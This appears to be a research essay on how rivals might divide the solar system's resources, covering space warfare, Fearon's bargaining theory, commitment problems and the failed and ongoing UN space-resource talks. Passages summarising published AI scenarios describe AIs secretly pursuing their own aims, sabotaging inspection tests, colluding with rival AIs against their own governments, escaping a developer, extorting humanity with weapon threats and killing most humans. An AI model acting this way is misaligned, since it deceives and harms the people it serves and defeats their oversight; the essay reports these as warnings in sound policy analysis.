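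The most detailed case for defence comes from the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who considered a war between two civilisations that each control a galaxy. In the podcaster Rob Wiblin's summary, lasers arrive without warning, but they are aimed using information that is millions of years old and would miss anything that had moved unpredictably. Projectiles can steer, but the defender can see them coming and push them off course with far less energy than it took to launch them. Invading ships must carry fuel for braking, and the braking would make them visible for thousands of years, according to the passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026).

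These arguments are much weaker for neighbouring stars. The galaxies in Millidge's example are 2.5 million light-years apart, whereas Alpha Centauri is 4.4 light-years away. Wiblin also notes that fixed targets such as Dyson swarms are exposed to lasers. A complete swarm at Earth's distance from its star would present about 7 × 10²² square metres to an attacker. Vaporising a square metre of metal collector weighing one kilogram takes roughly ten megajoules. Even if the collectors reflected 90% of the beam, an attacker with a complete swarm of its own could supply enough energy to destroy the whole facing side in about 15 hours, provided it had enough large mirrors to concentrate the light.

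Such an attack would wreck the swarm but would not give the attacker control of the star. The attacker would still have to send ships, slow them down in view of any survivors, and reach the remaining material before the survivors did. Sandberg adds that defenders could destroy the resources themselves before losing them. One estimate is that defenders of a star system could hold off an attacker's whole swarm with a fifth of their own, or possibly as little as a twentieth. These figures are guesses, and they apply much better to conquest than to destruction. Settlers could also make their industry harder to destroy by spreading it over many moving habitats, at some loss of efficiency.

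If defence has this advantage, the near-zero weight on the third stage is hard to justify, because the first division of the galaxy's stars could be permanent without anyone controlling the whole galaxy. The low weight makes more sense as a claim that the solar contest would already have decided who could take part.

### Resources that governments can control

Present governments might still care more about the Sun, because they could control what they took. A message to Alpha Centauri and back would take nearly nine years, and a government on Earth could not police a settlement at that distance. It could try to choose loyal settlers, but their descendants or successors might develop their own aims and become rivals. A government might therefore prefer to send machines that gather resources at other stars and ship them home without founding a settlement.

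Sending a kilogram of material home from another star at 10% of light speed would take nearly three million times the energy that Armstrong and Sandberg allow for launching and refining a usable kilogram from Mercury. Beamed power would be easier to send, but it would arrive years later and require enormous mirrors. The rest of the solar system is therefore a far better source for a government that wants more energy or matter under its own control.

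This preference could disappear if AI systems remained loyal without supervision. MacAskill argues that an AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely if its owners checked later versions against stored copies of the original. A government that trusted such a system could treat a distant settlement as its own, and would have much less reason to stop at the solar system.

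## When rivals would divide the solar system instead of fighting

Governments that want to control resources themselves will often want the same ones, because there is only one Sun. But a war over those resources would destroy some of them, so both sides should do better by agreeing on a division. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) worked out when such a division exists and why rational rivals might still fail to agree on it.

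### The range of deals that beat war

Suppose the winner of a war between A and B would take the whole solar system, and A would win with probability p. Fighting would cause losses of a to A and b to B, each measured as a fraction of the solar system's value to that side. War is then worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B. A prefers any share above p − a to fighting, and B would rather let A have any share below p + b than fight. The divisions between these two points, which both sides prefer to war, form the bargaining range. Its width, a + b, equals the two sides' combined losses from fighting.

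If rival A had a 70% chance of winning the whole solar system from rival B, and each side would lose the equivalent of 10% of it by fighting, war would be worth 60% of the solar system to A and 20% to B. Both would do better with any division that gave A between 60% and 80%.

Fearon measures the losses from war against the value of winning, which matters when the prize is as large as the Sun. If a war destroyed 99% of both sides' industry, they could rebuild it in under seven years by doubling it every year, and the Sun will shine for about five billion more. An actor that cared only about the total energy it used would therefore lose about a billionth of the prize by fighting. The bargaining range would be so narrow that a tiny disagreement about the odds of winning could eliminate it. A government that cared about the people the war would kill would count far greater losses, so it would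 accept many more divisions rather than fight.

Fearon considered three reasons rational rivals might still fight. They might hide what they know, the prize might be impossible to divide, or they might be unable to trust each other to keep a deal.

### Secrets and bluffs

If A and B each believed they had a 70% chance of winning, each would demand at least 60% of the solar system, and no division could satisfy both. Rational leaders with the same information should agree on the odds, so Fearon attributes such disagreements to information that one side has reason to hide.

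The 1904 war between Russia and Japan shows why talking may not help rivals avoid war. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at 50:50 if Japan attacked at once. Japan had better spies and knew how much its army had improved. But Russia had no reason to take Japan's word for it, and Japan could not explain how it planned to win without making the plan less likely to work.

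Rivals in space would have similar secrets, such as knowledge of a flaw in the software that steers the other side's collectors. AI could improve each side's estimates by analysing more satellite images and simulating more battles than human staffs can. But it would also give each side more to hide, since nobody can count a rival's AI systems from orbit or see how capable they are.

AI negotiators might get around this problem because their owners can erase them. Each side could send an AI system into a sealed computer, where the two systems would examine both sides' secret weapons and work out who would probably win. They would report only a proposed division, and their owners would then delete them. Japan could have proved its strength this way without giving away its plan. But both sides would have to trust the computer, the AI systems and the deletion process, and even the proposed division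 would reveal something about what the systems had seen.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, describes how an inspection could fail. American diplomats warn China that its leading AI secretly pursues its own aims, and offer to prove it if China gives them access to the AI. China suspects a trick and runs American-designed tests on its own computers instead. The AI passes, but it may have sabotaged the tests, since it was effectively in charge of security on those computers.

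Better information can also make war more likely. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) points out that Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted. In a race for space, a country with excellent AI forecasts might learn exactly how fast it was falling behind and become more willing to fight.

### Which prizes rivals can share

Fearon thought that indivisible prizes rarely cause wars, because rivals can take turns, draw lots or compensate the loser with something else. Mafia bosses, for example, have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Powell showed that a lottery beats a war even when the prize is indivisible. If A had a 70% chance of winning a war, the two sides could draw lots with the same odds. The draw would be worth 0.7 to A and 0.3 to B, while fighting would be worth 0.6 and 0.2, because each side would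 lose 0.1 to the war itself. The main difficulty is that the loser of the draw might refuse to hand over the prize.

Most of the solar system is easy to divide. Mercury alone has about 40 billion tonnes of material for every person alive, and rivals could split it by weight in any proportion. Sunlight can be split just as finely, but an agreement would have to guarantee each side an amount of light as well as a set of orbits, because collectors closer to the Sun can shade those farther out.

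A few places are harder to split, such as the best-lit ridges near the Moon's poles, the best launcher sites, and the asteroid Ceres. Rivals could still share the power from a ridge or the water from Ceres, but neither would want to give up a site that might help the other achieve military dominance, which can't be shared.

In 1939 Finland refused to give up some small islands that Stalin apparently wanted in order to defend Leningrad, partly because the Finns expected him to use them to press for more. The two countries then fought a war that Fearon thinks both wanted to avoid. In later work that Powell describes, Fearon found that a series of small concessions need not end in war if each one changes the odds of winning a war only slightly. A sudden jump in those odds is more dangerous. In Powell's version of the model, if war would destroy a tenth of the prize, it takes a jump of about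 11 percentage points to make war certain. It would therefore be safer for rivals to transfer sunlight a little at a time than to hand over all of Mercury at once.

### Promises that a stronger side would break

A commitment problem arises when both sides want a deal but one of them will later be able and willing to break it. Suppose A's industry is growing faster than B's, so B would win a war with probability 0.6 today but only 0.3 next year. Each side would lose 0.1 by fighting in either year.

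1. Fighting today is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to B.
2. Next year A would win with probability 0.7, so fighting would be worth 0.6 to A. A would not accept less, which leaves B with at most 0.4.
3. To stop B from attacking, A would have to give B at least another 0.1 today. Space yields almost nothing yet, so A has nothing there to give.
4. B attacks.

| Outcome | Worth to A | Worth to B |
|---|---|---|
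| War today | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Peace today, bargaining next year | At least 0.6 | At most 0.4 |
| Binding division, 40% to A and 60% to B | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Any binding division that gave B between 50% and 70% would leave both sides better off than war today. A would sign one to avoid an immediate attack. But next year A could get 0.6 by fighting, so it would have an incentive to break the deal, and B knows this. In Fearon's account, a declining state like B attacks because it "fears the peace it will have to accept", even if neither side has misjudged anything and it never expects its rival to attack.

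War breaks out in this example because B's chances fall by 0.3, more than the 0.2 the war would waste. Powell (2004) found the same mechanism in models of coups, civil wars and wars between states. Fearon's main historical case is 1914, when German leaders risked a war partly because they feared Russia's growing power, though he doubts that this fear alone caused the war.

Advanced AI could make such shifts much faster. If each side's chance of winning matched its share of their combined strength, B's fall from 0.6 to 0.3 would mean that A's strength had grown 3.5-fold relative to B's. A country whose economy grew 3% a year faster than its rival's would need about 42 years to gain that much. At that pace, the two could renegotiate every year, and B would never lose enough in a single year to justify a war. If A's industry doubled every year while B's stood still, the same shift would take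 22 months. If it doubled every month, the shift would take less than two months.

A could avoid the war by limiting its own lead. If B's chance of winning next year were at least 0.4, A could offer B as much as B would get by fighting today. On the same assumption about strength, and at one doubling a year, A would have to let B catch up by nearly eight months of growth. European powers sometimes did something similar, letting rivals gain territory to match their own gains. A could also give B money, technology or security on Earth. That might satisfy a government, but probably not an actor that valued a tenth of the Sun's output above anything on Earth.

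The same problem can arise without any growth if attacking first gives a large advantage. Suppose A would win with probability 0.7 by striking first, but only 0.45 if B struck first. If fighting would also lose each side 0.1 of the prize's value, striking first is worth 0.6 of the prize to A and 0.45 to B. These add up to more than the whole prize, so no division would stop both from attacking. The first factories in space will be easy to destroy, which might create an advantage this large. Fearon doubts that such advantages often cause wars by themselves, since the European powers had lived at peace with the same military technology before July 1914.

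Rivals can also choose war because deterrence uses too much of what they hold. Suppose two equal rivals each hold half the solar system and use more than a fifth of their half to deter the other. Each has less than 0.4 of the total left. War would give each an even chance of taking everything, which is worth 0.5 of the total, or 0.4 after subtracting 0.1 for each side's losses in the war. If the winner could then stop arming, both would do better to fight. Powell quotes President Eisenhower's worry in 1953 that the endless cost of deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war.

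Leaders may gain from a war that their country would do better to avoid. In one of Powell's models, a ruling group keeps most of the country's resources only while it stays in power. Suppose the group takes 90% of those resources while in power and 10% after losing it, and winning a war would raise its chance of staying in power from 50% to 90%. If the country had a 60% chance of winning and the war destroyed a tenth of the resources at stake, the group would prefer peace only if its country got about 89% of the solar system. The rival would concede at most 64%, so no division would satisfy both. A small group that had used AI to seize a state might be in this position.

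### Agreements that AI systems enforce

Governments have no higher authority to enforce their deals, so in *AI 2027* the American and Chinese AIs build one. They jointly design Consensus-1, a new AI whose overriding purpose is to uphold their treaty, and chips that can run only that AI. Both countries replace their old chips at the same pace, so neither can gain by stopping halfway. Once most chips on both sides run Consensus-1, a country that wanted to break the treaty would first have to win a civil war against Consensus-1.

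An enforcer like this would stop A from demanding more next year, so B would have no reason to attack today. But building it takes time, during which B's position would keep getting worse. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from the same team, allows nearly a year to make enough chips. In the meantime, countries shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and cut the fast cables between the remaining chips. These measures are expensive, but they keep the balance of power from shifting before the enforcer is ready. They depend on intelligence agencies keeping hidden computing power below 5% of the total.

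Both sides would have to know what the enforcer would actually do. *AI 2027* points out that a developer can write rules for an AI and train it to follow them, but can't check whether the training worked. If the AI systems that design the enforcer have aims of their own, they might secretly build those aims into it.

Deals are harder to enforce over long distances. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* discusses putting superintelligent surveillance on every probe to protect property rights among distant settlements, where news of a broken deal could take millions of years to spread. Within the solar system, the news would usually arrive in minutes or hours, so other parties could respond before the violator had gained much.

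### Who settles, and for how much

For most people, each additional unit of wealth matters less than the one before, which economists call diminishing returns. One per cent of the Sun's output is about 200 billion times what humans use now. A government that had it could meet almost any material need its citizens have today, and would have little reason to risk that share for a chance at the other 99%. It would also need security against a rival with 99% that could take its 1%.

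By contrast, an AI that wanted to run as many computers as possible would value resources in proportion to their amount. It would value all of the Sun's output 100 times as much as 1% of it, and an even chance of getting all of it as much as a guaranteed half.

Suppose a war cost nothing and each side had an even chance of winning everything. Two actors who valued resources in proportion to their amount would accept only an equal split. If both had diminishing returns, such as valuing a share at its square root, fighting would be worth only as much to each as a guaranteed quarter of the resources, so they would accept any division from 25:75 to 75:25.

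An actor that is more willing to settle may get a smaller share, as in the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario. A Chinese AI and an AI that has escaped from an American company threaten to attack humanity with conventional and biological weapons. They had recently estimated their chance of taking over at only 10%, yet they get 75% of space. By Fearon's formula, they could demand at most 10% plus whatever share humans would give up to avoid the war, so this outcome implies that humans would give up at least 65%. That is plausible if each additional share of space matters less to people than the last, since they would keep a quarter of space and trade the rest to prevent mass death.

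A deal made under threat would reward anyone who could make a similar threat. AI could make threats easier to build and more credible, since a system that reliably enforces treaties could also reliably carry out threats. A government could respond by binding its own AI to refuse all extortion, which would discourage anyone who had not yet made a threat. But if the extortioner had already bound its system to attack if refused, neither side could back down.

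### How published scenarios divide space

*AI 2027* has two endings with different deals. *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, recommends a different course for governments.

| Scenario | Who makes the deal | Division of space |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | An AI loyal to its American developers and a Chinese AI with its own aims | Most to the American side, the rest to the Chinese AI |
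| *AI 2027*, race ending | American and Chinese AIs that both have their own aims | No separate shares; a joint successor pursues both sets of aims |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | The Chinese AI, the escaped American AI and an AI loyal to the United States | 50% to the Chinese AI, 25% to the escaped AI, 25% to the United States and its allies |
| *AI 2040* | The American and Chinese governments, which agree to slow AI development | Each person receives a share and may sell it |

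In the slowdown ending, the Chinese AI approaches its American counterpart in July 2028 and admits it doesn't care about China. The two AIs divide space by something close to a game-theoretic calculation. The Chinese AI agrees to let the American side overthrow China's government in return for a few extra per cent of space. The government believes it has signed an ordinary peace treaty, and falls in about 2030. China as a country therefore gets no share it can control.

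The race ending is worse for everyone except the AIs. The two rival AIs avoid a war with each other, but Consensus-1, which they designed, serves only them and not the people they were supposed to represent. It kills nearly all humans in mid-2030 and has rings of satellites around the Sun by 2035.

When AIs divide space in these scenarios, they mostly don't face the obstacles that Fearon describes. The negotiators estimate one another's strength well, the resources are divisible, and Consensus-1 makes the deal binding. These assumptions make a peaceful division easy, so the scenarios are weak evidence that real rivals would manage one. They are more useful as a warning that AI negotiators could reach a deal that is efficient for themselves but harms their owners.

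*AI 2040* assumes that people stay in charge. In its scenario, the United States and China act in time to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* calls a joint system for regulating AI the plan's linchpin. The plan also relies on each side being able to destroy the other's computing power, which would give a country that fell behind some leverage later on. But a summary by Rodriguez and Cox describes "economic growth roughly doubling every year" even during this slowdown, so a modest difference in growth could still shift power quickly. The epilogue proposes giving everyone a share of space, but only after the two governments have solved their commitment problem.

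None of these scenarios shows the American and Chinese governments knowingly dividing space while each still controls its own AI. *AI 2027* comes closest in December 2027, when officials consider a pause, a joint project and an international regulator. They agree on nothing because neither government wants to appear to give in, and neither believes the available technology could prove that the other is being honest.

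## Why treaties to share space resources have failed, and the talks now under way

Governments have had more than 50 years to agree on how to share space resources, without the pressure of a race. They came closest in December 1979, when the UN General Assembly adopted the Moon Agreement without a vote, but no country that has put a person into orbit has ratified it.

### How the Moon Agreement came about

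Argentina proposed rules for the Moon's resources in 1970, and the Soviet Union followed with a draft Moon treaty in 1971. The Soviet draft did not go far enough for developing countries, which wanted the Moon declared the "common heritage of mankind", as the General Assembly had declared the deep seabed in 1970. The phrase means roughly that everyone has a claim to the benefits and nobody may take the resources on their own terms. The United States was willing to accept it, but the Soviet Union resisted it for most of the decade, arguing that a heritage implies ownership and that nobody may own the Moon.

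The negotiations took place in COPUOS, which had 47 members by the late 1970s and decided by consensus, so one superpower could hold up the whole text. UN COPUOS's *Report of the Legal Sub-Committee on the Work of its Eighteenth Session* (1979) shows that the treaty was still a draft that April. The compromise reached a few months later is in Article 11, which calls the Moon and its resources the common heritage of mankind but adds that this idea "finds its expression in the provisions of this Agreement". This limited the phrase's meaning to what the rest of the treaty provided, which both sides could accept.

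The agreement covers the Moon and every other celestial body in the solar system except Earth, including Mercury and the asteroids. No state, company or person may own the surface, the subsurface or "natural resources in place". States may take scientific samples and use local materials to support their missions. For larger-scale use, the parties promise to set up an international regime once exploitation "is about to become feasible". The regime's aims would include sharing the benefits equitably, with special consideration for developing countries and for countries that had contributed to exploring the Moon.

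The agreement has no formula for the shares, no voting rule for the future regime and no test of when mining is about to become feasible. Postponing these questions made the text easier to adopt in 1979, but it would make them harder to settle later. When mining is about to begin, governments will have a good idea of who will do it, and the leader will have the least reason to share. This is the kind of commitment problem Fearon described, because the hardest bargaining is left until one side no longer needs a deal.

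### The campaign in the US Senate

The State Department thought the agreement was compatible with private mining. It read the words "in place" as allowing a miner to own material after digging it up, and it denied that mining would have to wait for the international regime.

The L5 Society, an American group with several thousand members that promoted space colonies, disagreed. It hired Leigh Ratiner, a lawyer who had worked on the seabed negotiations, to lobby the Senate. In those negotiations, developing countries were asking for an international authority with its own mining company, the power to limit production and a right to obtain private firms' technology. The opponents mainly argued that if "common heritage" led to such an authority for the seabed, it would lead to one for the Moon, and that nobody would invest in the meantime.

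Frank Church and Jacob Javits, the senior Democrat and senior Republican on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, urged the Secretary of State not to sign the agreement. A Senate subcommittee held hearings in July 1980. President Carter's administration never signed the agreement, so the Senate never voted on it. President Reagan's administration, which rejected the seabed treaty in 1982, had no interest in reviving the agreement.

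The treaty contains no ban on mining before the regime exists, although its opponents claimed it did. Their objection about investment was stronger, because a company can hardly judge whether a mine will be profitable if an unknown body may later impose an unknown levy on it. The politics also favoured the opponents. Ratification needs two thirds of the Senate, so 34 senators could have blocked it, and no American industry expected to gain enough from the treaty to lobby for it.

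The Soviet Union didn't sign the agreement either. China joined COPUOS only in 1980, after the negotiations had ended, and has not joined the agreement. France and India signed but never ratified it. The agreement came into force in July 1984, after its fifth ratification. When it was due for review in 1994, COPUOS recommended that the General Assembly take no action.

The Moon Agreement has 17 parties: Armenia, Australia, Austria, Belgium, Chile, Kazakhstan, Kuwait, Lebanon, Mexico, Morocco, the Netherlands, Pakistan, Peru, the Philippines, Turkey, Uruguay and Venezuela. Saudi Arabia was also a party, but it gave notice of withdrawal in January 2023 and left a year later. It had signed the Artemis Accords in July 2022, which probably influenced the decision. But the Accords don't require signatories to leave the agreement, and Australia, Mexico and the Netherlands belong to both.

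### Two attempts at repair

The Hague Space Resources Governance Working Group, whose framework for priority rights never became law, tried to avoid the Moon Agreement's mistakes. Its 2017 *Draft building blocks* rejected a comprehensive set of rules as "neither necessary nor feasible". The group wanted states to add rules step by step, as technology and practice developed. It adopted twenty "Building Blocks" in November 2019, according to a proposal to the UN by the Outer Space Institute, a Canadian-based network of experts.

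The priority rights in the Building Blocks would cover a limited area for a limited time. The framework encourages operators to share benefits but rules out compulsory payments. This removes the levy that had worried American opponents in 1980, along with most of what developing countries had wanted from the common heritage.

Adding rules step by step makes sense if technology changes more slowly than diplomats can negotiate. The Hague group took nearly four years to agree on twenty non-binding paragraphs. A space industry that doubled every year would grow almost 16-fold in that time.

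The Space Treaty Project, which the Californian lawyer Dennis O'Brien founded in 2017, would keep the Moon Agreement and add an "implementation agreement" to set up the promised regime. It follows the model of the seabed treaty, which states changed in this way in 1994 to remove most of the features that the United States and other industrial countries disliked. In the central trade, which O'Brien calls a "grand bargain", companies would receive property rights in return for accepting public obligations. The project promises governance "without a new government", so the bargain would rely largely on existing institutions.

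O'Brien's proposal addresses the complaint that nobody knows what the regime would look like. But the seabed precedent is discouraging. Although the 1994 changes brought in many industrial countries that had stayed out, the United States has still not ratified the seabed treaty.

### The COPUOS working group

COPUOS took up the question again in 2021, when it set up a working group on space resources. UNOOSA, the UN's space office, sets out the group's mandate on its page *Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities*. The group collects information, studies existing law and considers whether a further framework would help. It must also draft a set of "initial recommended principles" by 2027 and suggest further work, which may include rules on benefit-sharing. The principles would not be a treaty, but COPUOS would still have to accept them by consensus, and the General Assembly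 might then adopt them as a resolution.

Governments and observers sent in proposals before drafting began. Luxembourg and the Netherlands' *Building blocks for the development of an international framework* (2024) presented the Hague text to the group. Steven Freeland, an Australian law professor and then the group's vice-chair, circulated a first draft in March 2025. UN COPUOS's *Initial draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities* (2025) has ten principles on which Freeland saw a common understanding "in general terms", and a separate part for clauses that lacked one.

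The members were far apart in July 2025. That month's version, Freeland and Ahmed's *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities*, added several rival proposals without naming the countries behind them. One member wanted states to consider a special international body to ensure compliance. Another wanted technology transfer and UN mechanisms for sharing benefits. A third proposed replacing the preamble and the review clause with text that described the principles as "enabling", voluntary and useful to investors. Members had also not settled whether states "shall" or "should" follow the principles.

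Two more drafts followed in October and December. Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025) lists the clause on whether extraction counts as appropriation among those still disputed in October.

The talks also suffered from the UN's shortage of cash. Jardine (2025) reported in *UNCOPUOS Legal Subcommittee 2025 Updates* that the space office had cut staff travel and limited itself to core meetings. In April 2026 the Legal Subcommittee, to which the working group reports, met formally for six days instead of the previous year's two weeks and limited each general statement to four minutes, according to UNOOSA's *Legal Subcommittee* (2026). The subcommittee set aside four more days for informal talks.

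The working group nevertheless scheduled 11 meetings between 13 and 24 April and went through the preamble, the definitions and the principles in that order. These meetings produced a series of drafts, some full of square brackets marking words that delegations had not agreed on. The members asked Freeland, by now the chair, and the vice-chair to prepare a consolidated text by early September. They also planned up to six meetings before the next session and aimed for consensus by 2027, as Freeland reported in the United Nations' *Outer Space* transcripts.

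The consolidated draft came out around the first of these meetings, on 24 September 2026. Ünüvar (2026) explains in *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS* that Freeland had selected, combined or removed earlier alternatives. Ünüvar, a law lecturer who advises an observer organisation at COPUOS, thinks the principles may become the foundations of international law on space resources. The draft shows where Freeland thinks agreement is possible, but members can still reopen any of it before the Legal Subcommittee meets in April 2027.

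### What the principles would allow

The table sets out the main points as they stood in the March and July 2025 drafts.

| Issue | Main text | Disputed additions |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriation | Mining must not amount to national appropriation | Extraction "does not inherently constitute" appropriation |
| Safety zones | States avoid harmful interference and consult on request | States may set up temporary zones around mining sites |
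| Benefit-sharing | Mining is for the benefit of all humankind | Possible later rules for sharing proceeds or extracted material |
| Notice | States report the nature, place and results of mining | States report their plans before they start |
| Damage | States restore sites as far as practicable | States avoid exhausting a site or destroying a celestial body |
| Institutions | States may review the principles through COPUOS | A possible later body for licensing, monitoring or settling disputes |

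Most of the main text repeats the Outer Space Treaty or builds cautiously on it. It usefully adds that states should give due regard to countries that cannot yet mine in space but may want to later. Nearly everything that would settle who may take which resources is in the right-hand column.

The disputed clause on appropriation closely follows the Artemis Accords. Some governments told COPUOS in 2025 that national mining laws breach the Outer Space Treaty, while others defended the laws as legal and necessary for innovation, according to the National Space Society's *Key Themes from the 68th Session of COPUOS* (2025). Mexico welcomed the first draft that year but insisted on shared benefit and non-appropriation, according to a United Nations transcript.

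Members also disagree about what should follow the principles. In April 2026 the United States told the subcommittee that existing law is effective and that no further binding agreements are needed on the fundamental issues. Greece suggested learning from the regimes for the seabed, radio frequencies and Antarctica, according to a United Nations transcript of the same meeting. The American position allows for voluntary principles, but not for the regime promised in the Moon Agreement.

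The safety-zone clause requires zones to be temporary and necessary for safety, but does not limit their size or number. The drafts leave these details to possible later work. Benefit-sharing is even less developed, as the main text includes no percentage, fund or payment. The disputed additions only allow states to discuss such things in future.

Vylegzhanin and Muntian (2025) conclude in *Space Resource Activities in the UN* that the draft is a compromise that could win broad support without resolving the fundamental disagreements. That was also true of the Moon Agreement in 1979, but governments can adopt the principles without parliamentary ratification, so this compromise has a better chance of surviving.

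### Why the talks keep stalling

Any member of COPUOS can block a clause, and the committee has grown from 28 members when it negotiated the Outer Space Treaty to 110 now. If each member independently had a 2% chance of blocking a clause, the clause would have a 57% chance of passing with 28 members and an 11% chance with 110. The real odds fall less steeply because countries often act in groups.

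The consensus rule can't be the whole explanation, because COPUOS did reach consensus on the Moon Agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted the text in committee and then declined to be bound by it. The rule encourages this outcome, because the easiest way to remove an objection is to make the wording vague, and vague wording worries opponents at home.

Sandler (2025), in *Governing Outer Space*, blames the failure on the number of competing priorities. Some states want to secure rights to resources, some want a share of the benefits, and others care most about arms control or safety zones. A new treaty would have to satisfy them all. Sandler proposes regular conferences of the Outer Space Treaty's parties, which could agree on what terms such as "appropriation" mean without amending the treaty, avoiding another ratification fight in the Senate. But the parties would still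 have to agree on the meaning, and the working group has been stuck on that point.

Any scheme to share space resources would be lopsided, because the few countries that could mine in space would pay for it while most of the others would only receive. The majority can refuse consent in COPUOS but cannot stop a launch. A treaty that the capable countries reject therefore achieves little, as the Moon Agreement's list of parties shows. The Outer Space Treaty succeeded partly because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union knew in January 1967 who would reach the Moon first, so each gained protection against the other's claims by giving up its own.

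There is also no revenue to share. In 2020 NASA agreed to buy small amounts of lunar soil from companies for a total of $25,001, mainly to set a precedent for sales. Ministers have little reason to spend years on a dispute over so little money. A government that agreed to share would give up unknown future revenue and get nothing now, which is hard to defend at home. In principle, though, the lack of revenue should make a deal easier, because no company yet has profits to defend.

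National laws have since weakened the bargaining position of countries that want a share. Their consent is worth less to a mining company that can get ownership rights elsewhere, and since 2015 companies have been able to get them from the United States, Luxembourg, Japan or the UAE. In *Space resources in the evolutionary course of space lawmaking*, the legal scholar Brian Israel argues that the American act of 2015 matters less for its content than as a sign of change in who makes space law. The Artemis Accords extend the same approach. They had 61 signatories during the April 2026 session and 77 by late October. Each country decides for itself whether to join, so opponents cannot block the others from joining.

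### Whether the principles could restrain a growing industry

The principles could help even if they aren't binding. COPUOS adopted voluntary guidelines on space debris in 2007, and several governments later wrote similar rules into their licences. The 2025 drafts ask states to authorise and supervise private miners in line with the principles, so states could make them binding on companies through licences. Regular reports on where mining takes place and what it produces would also help rivals notice fast growth early.

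Governments follow voluntary rules less readily as the burden of complying grows. Officials at several national space agencies told Sandler that they weigh costs and benefits when deciding how far to apply COPUOS's sustainability guidelines. In a race, the burden could be very heavy. A three-month delay for consultations would leave an industry that doubles every year 16% smaller at every later date than it would otherwise have been, and one that doubles every month 88% smaller.

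The scope of the principles is another problem. The 2025 drafts define space resources as natural, non-living material that someone can extract, and bracketed words exclude solar energy and satellite orbits. If those words stay in the text, an actor could build a Dyson swarm and take most of the Sun's output, and the principles would apply only to the material in the swarm's collectors.

The disputed clause against exhausting sites or destroying celestial bodies is the only one that plainly addresses taking Mercury apart, but it is poorly designed for that purpose. Mining a million tonnes could destroy an asteroid 100 metres wide, but would remove only about three parts in a million billion of Mercury. The clause would stop some of the first small mines but allow the early stages of a vast project. The draft has no threshold that would trigger a review before the last few doublings in the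 scale of mining, when most of the planet would disappear.

The principles might loosen the law. If COPUOS agreed by consensus that extraction is not inherently appropriation, lawyers would cite that as a reading of Article II now shared by China and Russia. The permission to mine could then gain legal force through the Outer Space Treaty while the limits on mining remained voluntary. The July 2025 draft includes bracketed wording that the principles do not affect states' existing rights and obligations. That wording would weaken this argument but probably not end it.

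The principles as written in 2025 would help a few careful operators avoid interfering with one another, but they would not restrain an actor whose industry doubled every year or faster. States could revise them as mining developed, but only through COPUOS, where a country that had pulled far ahead could block any stricter rule by withholding its consent.

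## Choosing a rule for dividing the resources

The COPUOS drafts don't address how much of the solar system anyone should get. Rules proposed outside those talks range from letting the first arrivals keep what they take to leaving most of the solar system alone.

### First arrivals and land claims

First come, first served is the rule closest to present practice, and the United States is its main defender. In 2016 a State Department legal adviser, quoted in The Space Review, called the American view that the Outer Space Treaty permits mining the "better reading". The rule needs no negotiation and rewards whoever pays for exploration. Its main defect is that it also rewards haste. Forethought warns that a free-for-all could lead rivals to waste resources just to claim more of them, and a short head start near the Sun could become a permanent majority share.

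The Space Settlement Institute, an American non-profit, wants governments to recognise settlements' land claims. Its proposed Space Settlement Prize Act would let a permanent settlement on the Moon or Mars claim and sell the land around its base. The Institute's *Who Legally Owns the Land When SpaceX Builds a City* argues that the Moon produces nothing worth shipping to Earth, so land is the most valuable thing a settlement could sell. The Institute tries to get around the ban on national appropriation by relying on a principle it finds in civil-law countries such as France, that use and occupation can create ownership without a grant from a sovereign.

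That answer is weak because Article II of the Outer Space Treaty rules out appropriation "by means of use or occupation". The proposal also suits towns better than automated industry. Selling land could pay for homes and shops, but an actor covering the Moon with machines wouldn't need buyers. Land claims also don't cover sunlight or orbits around the Sun.

### Shares for states, people and economies

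Equal shares per state have a working precedent in the ITU's plan that reserves a geostationary position for every country. Ternier's *Governing the Commons Beyond Earth* discusses James Schwartz's proposal for state-held mining rights modelled on the ITU, though Ternier leans towards rules like those for the deep seabed. States sign treaties as equals, so equal shares are easy to defend in a negotiation. They are much harder to defend to citizens, because India's 1.5 billion people would get the same total as Luxembourg's 680,000.

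*AI 2040* recommends giving each person a share of the resources. *Splitting the sun equally*, a 2026 sketch, describes how this might work for sunlight. Each of nine billion people would own one nine-billionth of the Sun's output, measured in watts. Anyone who collected more than their share would have to rent the rest from other people. Owners would set their prices in a shared database, which would match each collector with the cheapest share still available.

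Such a rule seems unlikely to hold back solar industry in its early days, despite the concern raised in the sketch. One share would be about 4 × 10¹⁶ watts, more than 2,000 times the world's current energy use. A single owner who started with one square kilometre of collectors at Earth's distance from the Sun and doubled the area every year would owe no rent for about 25 years. The bigger problem is that the few states able to take most of the sunlight would have to accept a small part of it.

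Shares by economic weight would suit those states better. As in Davidson's proportional scenario, the balance of power would stay the same, so the strongest would have less reason to break the deal. Intelsat, an international satellite organisation founded in 1964, worked on a similar principle, with members' ownership and votes depending on how much they invested. The American share was about 61% at first. Later rules tied investment to each member's use of the satellites, so the shares could change. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* suggests it as a possible model for an international AI project.

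A permanent division by economic output would lock in the inequality of the year used to set the shares, and would give countries a reason to grow as fast as possible before that year. According to *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, *AI 2040*'s supplement on space warns that people who expect a division by bargaining power will compete for position during an intelligence explosion instead of cooperating to reduce its risks. Negotiators could base the shares on a past year's output, but a country that had since overtaken its rivals would probably refuse.

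### Auctions, rent and lotteries

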